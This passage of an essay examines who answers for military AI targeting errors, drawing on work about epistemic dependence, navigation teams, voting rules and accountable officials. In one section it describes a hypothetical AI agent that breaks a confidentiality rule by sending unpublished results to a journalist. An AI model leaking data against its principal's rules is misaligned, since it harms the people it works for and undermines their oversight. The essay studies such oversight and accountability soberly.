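Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that scientists are in the same position. His main example is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured how often a certain kind of particle appears. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years in total collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the 99 authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

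Hardwig sets out the structure of such knowledge as a chain, which could be adapted to a strike as follows:

- A tester knows that nine of the software's flags in ten are right in this town.
- An analyst knows that today's drone video shows soldiers carrying ammunition into the building.
- A targeting officer knows that the tester and the analyst know these things, and that together they make the building a weapons store.
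- The commander knows that the targeting officer knows this.

On Hardwig's account, either the commander knows "vicariously" that the building is a weapons store, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows this and no single member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. If only groups can know such things, there may be no one person with the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

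Vicarious knowledge seems the better description for assigning blame. A commander who hears from a competent tester that the software fails in snow, and then uses it in snow, cannot excuse the decision by saying they never saw the data. The philosopher Ben Almassi goes further in his reply to Hardwig, *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. He agrees that people depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's claim that an expert's word gives them no evidence for what they believe.

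This kind of knowledge works only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. At Minab, the analyst who had noticed the school had that evidence but was outside the chain.

Long chains are also less reliable. If five people in a chain are each right 95 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and any one mistake makes the conclusion unsound, the conclusion will be sound only 77 percent of the time.

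A commander who doubts an expert can ask a second expert about the first. Hardwig points out that this only extends the commander's reliance on experts. Outsiders can sometimes spot bias or dishonesty, but usually only another expert can tell whether a technical argument is sound. Other people who know how to test are therefore best placed to catch a tester's mistake.

### A navigation team that catches its own mistakes

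Edwin Hutchins, a researcher who had worked for the US Navy, found that the crews on the bridges of its ships were good at dividing oversight and responsibility. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he argues that a group can have abilities that nobody could predict from its members' abilities.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how such a team brings a ship into harbour. Up to ten people work in a cycle that usually repeats every three minutes, and none of them is aware of everything that is going on. Two of them, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument and read out the direction of each. A recorder writes these down and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws three lines on the chart. Others measure the depth of the water or supervise.

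In *Learning from Error*, a study of several ships, Seifert and Hutchins found that navigation teams made errors at surprisingly high rates but detected and corrected virtually all of them. Plotting the ship's position with three lines exposes some errors. Two lines on a chart will nearly always cross somewhere, even if one of them is wrong, but a wrong third line makes a large triangle that the plotter can see.

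Seifert and Hutchins identify four things that a person needs in order to catch someone else's error:

| What the person needs | On the bridge | In a targeting team |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the error or some sign of it | Team members see and overhear each other | The analyst's note has to reach the people choosing targets |
| Knowledge of how the task should go | Senior members have done the junior jobs | The reviewer has analysed images before |
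| Attention to spare | Workload leaves time to watch others | The reviewer has more than 20 seconds |
| A different perspective | The plotter thinks about directions, the observer only about digits | One person checks who uses the building, another its shape |

The second row is at risk when software takes over the junior jobs, because a plotter recognises an observer's typical mistakes from having been an observer. If software does all the first readings of drone video, the officers who supervise it in twenty years may never have learned how those readings go wrong. Bainbridge worried about operators who have never run a plant by hand, and here the same problem would affect whole teams.

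Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors. Seifert and Hutchins note that this person could instead help with the calculations, which might reduce the number of errors but would leave fewer people to notice them.

These results come from teams that all did their jobs satisfactorily, so they do not show how often teams fail. Adding people or messages doesn't always help. Hutchins ran computer simulations of communicating groups and found that more communication was sometimes worse. A heavy workload causes more errors and leaves people less attention for catching them.

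A navigation team also has better evidence than a targeting team. It takes new measurements of the coastline every few minutes, while the reviewers at Minab kept returning to one record. A targeting team would need something like the third line on the chart, a source independent of the first two that visibly conflicts with them when one is wrong.

After a ship's equipment broke down, its navigation team had to find a new way to divide the calculations. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, concludes that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. Each person adjusted to the task in front of them, and together these adjustments produced a method that worked. For a while, the ship depended on a method that nobody on board understood as a whole, which is a problem for the view that control requires understanding. The senior officers could still have met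 the tracing condition if they knew roughly how reliable their team was and accepted that they would answer for the ship running aground.

### Judgement in advance or on the spot

If nobody can understand everything during an attack, an army could do more of its thinking beforehand. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human overrides become less reliable as the stakes rise.

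In Santoro's example, a report links a threat to a white van, and any white van could be harmless or full of explosives. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass and 10 carry explosives. On a strict setting, the software flags 5 of the 10, along with 2 harmless vans. On a looser setting, it flags 9 of the 10, along with 40 harmless vans. The looser setting catches 4 more dangerous vans but puts 38 more innocent drivers at risk.

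Santoro thinks senior people should make that choice before the operation, because exhausted soldiers at the roadside would each make it differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions. If a situation is too new for a well-trained model to handle, Santoro sees no reason to expect one hurried person to do better.

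This argument is convincing about the setting, which involves a value judgement that no one should improvise. It is less convincing about single decisions, because Santoro argues against an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and a soldier who can see children in the back of the van has more. Monitoring for unusual patterns would probably not save a bakery that was wrongly targeted, since one wrong target may not change the pattern.

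In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues the opposite from experience. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. He authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

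Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat, where a crouching child might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, and that software pointing out contradictions might have helped him in 2009. But he holds that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in close combat, a strong claim to base on the weaknesses of existing systems.

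His story is also weak evidence for human judgement, since a skilled officer on the spot made the mistake. The snipers and the machine-gunners may have been looking at the same people, so their reports may not have been independent. The story better supports having somebody who will answer for the result, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Santoro proposes spreading accountability along the chain, so that an engineer who ignored known faults would bear more of it than one who followed the rules. That seems fair, but it could mean that many people are each only slightly at fault for a soldier's injury.

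Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to combine judgement made in advance with a clearly accountable person when AI agents carry out long series of actions by themselves. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot approve every reply without doing most of the work herself, so she writes down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. She later inspects what it did and revises the rules.

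If the agent sends a journalist some unpublished results, Baum and colleagues would look for one of four failures:

- **Specification:** she never told it that unpublished work was confidential.
- **Translation:** she intended the rule, but the instructions that the agent received did not capture it.
- **Compliance:** the agent had the rule and broke it.
- **Inspection:** earlier records showed the same mistake and nobody acted on them.

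Responsibility may lie in a different place for each failure. But the head of the group must answer for the leak in every case, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. Answering here means explaining her reasons to the people affected, so it is a lighter burden than guilt.

The method depends on learning from mistakes, which is tolerable when a mistake is an embarrassing email, but much less so when an army refines its rules after mistaken strikes that kill people.

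Armed forces already hold people responsible for machines they are told not to control. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep both hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the take-off more safely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the pilot is still responsible. Kahn expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when ships run aground.

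The Navy can count launches and knows when one has failed, so the comparison works best for systems with a similar record. Without such a record, a rule that makes the operator responsible may only create a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

### People who connect developers and users

The gap between programmers who know a system's limits and commanders who know their duty might be easier to close if someone were assigned to do it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the word "integrators" for people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. The paper mainly concerns advice to political leaders on whether to go to war, but the role would be much the same for targeting.

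Integrators have to tell developers what users need and tell users what the output means. Müller and colleagues use the Japanese navy's codes in the Second World War to show what can happen when integrators do this badly. Users can compromise a code even if its mathematics is sound. In 1942 the Americans suspected that the codeword AF meant Midway Island, so they broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the Americans' suspicion. Better training might have taught the users not to repeat a codeword for the same place.

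An integrator for the Patriot system could have made sure the test results about misclassified aircraft reached the people who trained the crews. This would have been cheap and needed no new technology.

Integrators have less power than the importance of their role suggests. They may be temporary outside contractors, while the users are generals and ministers who can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators in this position may keep quiet about problems. They recommend mandatory training, minimum standards, better contracts and required discussions between integrators and users. They also list ten areas that all three groups should work through, from the choice of data to plans for an emergency shutdown.

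*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a study of online communities concerned with AI agents, supports treating control as something a team achieves through its roles, access to information and rights to intervene. Integrators would have the information, but Müller and colleagues' proposals give them few rights to intervene. Integrators would be a much stronger safeguard if they could suspend a system until users had seen its test results, though commanders would probably resist giving a contractor that power during a war.

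### AI tools that check other AI tools

Human reviewers are slow and scarce, so an organisation might use other AI systems for some of the checking. The traffic light that helped doctors notice ChatGPT's planted errors was a small example. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for making such models more reliable, finds that several diverse checkers can reduce random errors and increase coverage. However, using several checkers does not remove a bias they all share, and a badly designed vote among them may favour fluent answers over correct ones.

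Statisticians have a simple way to express the problem. If an organisation averages the scores of *n* checkers, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as steady as the average of this many independent checkers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Number of AI checkers | Worth if *r* is 0.1 | Worth if *r* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

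If checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred checkers are about as useful as two independent ones. Correlations that high are plausible if companies build the checkers from similar models and train them on similar data. An organisation could lower the correlation by showing one checker the target record and another only this week's photographs.

Someone then has to check the checkers' work. Asking another AI system to do this is like asking one expert to vouch for another, which Hardwig thought would only lengthen the chain of reliance on experts.

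People could test the checkers instead of rereading their work. A review team could plant a few hundred known errors among real cases and count how many got past all of them. This would suit an office with weeks to spare, and a duty officer could use the results to decide which warnings to take seriously. The test would miss the kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

### Three officers and two questions

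All these proposals add people, which worsens the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about government decisions to which many officials contribute.

A vote can produce the problem even when everyone is honest and careful. Suppose three officers must decide whether to strike a building. The strike is permitted only if the building is a weapons store and the families next door have left, and the officers vote on each condition separately.

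| | Is it a weapons store? | Have the families left? | Does the officer think the strike is permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the army strikes, although two of the three officers think it should not. If they had also voted on the strike itself, their three majority verdicts would have been inconsistent.

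Now suppose that the families had left but the building was a bakery, and the strike killed the people working in it. Officer C was right about everything and still cast a vote that the strike needed, since a second "no" on whether the families had left would have stopped it. Officer A was mistaken about the building, but so was Officer B, who thought the strike was wrong. Nobody lied or was careless, and one of the officers knew that the building was not a weapons store.

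The army can choose a different voting rule, which affects how many mistakes get through. The figures below assume that each officer is right about each question 80 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. An unjustified strike is one that fails exactly one of the two conditions.

| Rule | Justified strikes approved | Unjustified strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each question | 80 percent | 9 percent |
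| Majority on the strike itself | 70 percent | 7 percent |
| All three must approve the strike | 26 percent | 0.4 percent |

Requiring all three to agree would prevent nearly all unjustified strikes but also block about three quarters of the justified ones. As with Santoro's white vans, someone has to decide in advance which mistakes are worse. Whoever writes the voting rule therefore shares responsibility for its results, even though they don't vote.

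### Holding the organisation responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting examples of this kind to argue that a group can form a judgement of its own. The group of three officers judged that the strike was permitted, and one cannot find that judgement by asking what most of its members believed. Pettit adds that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and controls what it does. An army can usually meet these conditions, since it gathers evidence, applies the laws of war and can change its procedures.

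There is also a practical argument for holding organisations responsible. If only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their work so that nobody did enough to deserve blame, and no one could be held to account for any resulting deaths. Holding the organisation responsible reduces the incentive to do this.

Pettit concludes that there can be a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider this conclusion hasty and attribute it mainly to the method used to reach it. Thompson had earlier argued that the usual responses to the problem of many hands, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen.

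Those questions make it easier to assign responsibility among the three officers than the vote suggests. A, B and C each cast at least one vote that the strike needed. If B and C knew how the votes would combine, they could see that a strike they opposed was about to go ahead. They then had time to object, and would be at fault for keeping silent. If nobody had told them the rule, the person who designed it would be more at fault.

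The organisation and its members can therefore be responsible together. A state can pay the bakers' families without establishing whether an officer kept quiet, and disciplining that officer would not fix the voting rule. The danger in Pettit's approach is that an organisation may accept responsibility in order to end the inquiry. An army that says "we failed" and pays compensation may never have to publish who knew what.

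Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that when people work with AI, the ability to decide and act emerges from their interaction and does not belong neatly to either side. If software had selected which photographs the three officers saw, it would have influenced all their votes, so the people who chose that software would also have played a part in the decision. Bode describes models of control that cover a system's whole life, from research and testing to use, evaluation and retirement, with different people involved at each stage.

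### One official who answers for the process

Britain took another approach with its banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold senior bankers to account. Since 2016, senior managers have had written statements of their responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can act against the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager did not make the bad decision or know about it.

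An army could apply the same idea to a targeting system. One named general would answer for whether the system had passed tests in the places where the army used it, its records were current and reviewers had enough time. The general would not have to approve each strike or understand how the software works internally. This would deliberately meet the tracing condition, because the post would give someone the means to learn how the system fails and a clear warning that they would be blamed. It would also address the responsibility vacuum at the policy level, where there is time to think.

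*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) makes a related proposal for governments. An independent investigation would identify both the individual actions and the structural defects behind a failure, and the government could then designate specific people as overseers. The advantage of investigating first is that these overseers would know which defects they had inherited.

The named senior official could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding someone legally responsible without matching control can be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. A general who must answer for a system therefore needs the power to delay it, limit its pace or withdraw it, and some protection when the government objects. The "reasonable steps" test would also protect a general who did everything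 sensible from being punished for an error that nobody could have expected.

Long delays between a mistake and its consequences are harder to deal with. The record on the school in Minab was wrong for about ten years, long enough for several officers to have held such a post. Each could have said that the record was already out of date when they arrived. The army could reduce this problem by making each new officer sign for the state of the records after an independent check of a sample.

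The rule also works only if someone outside the organisation can enforce it. Bank regulators can demand documents and publish their findings. The Pentagon investigates itself, but if an official were named in advance, Congress and the families of the dead would at least know whom to question.
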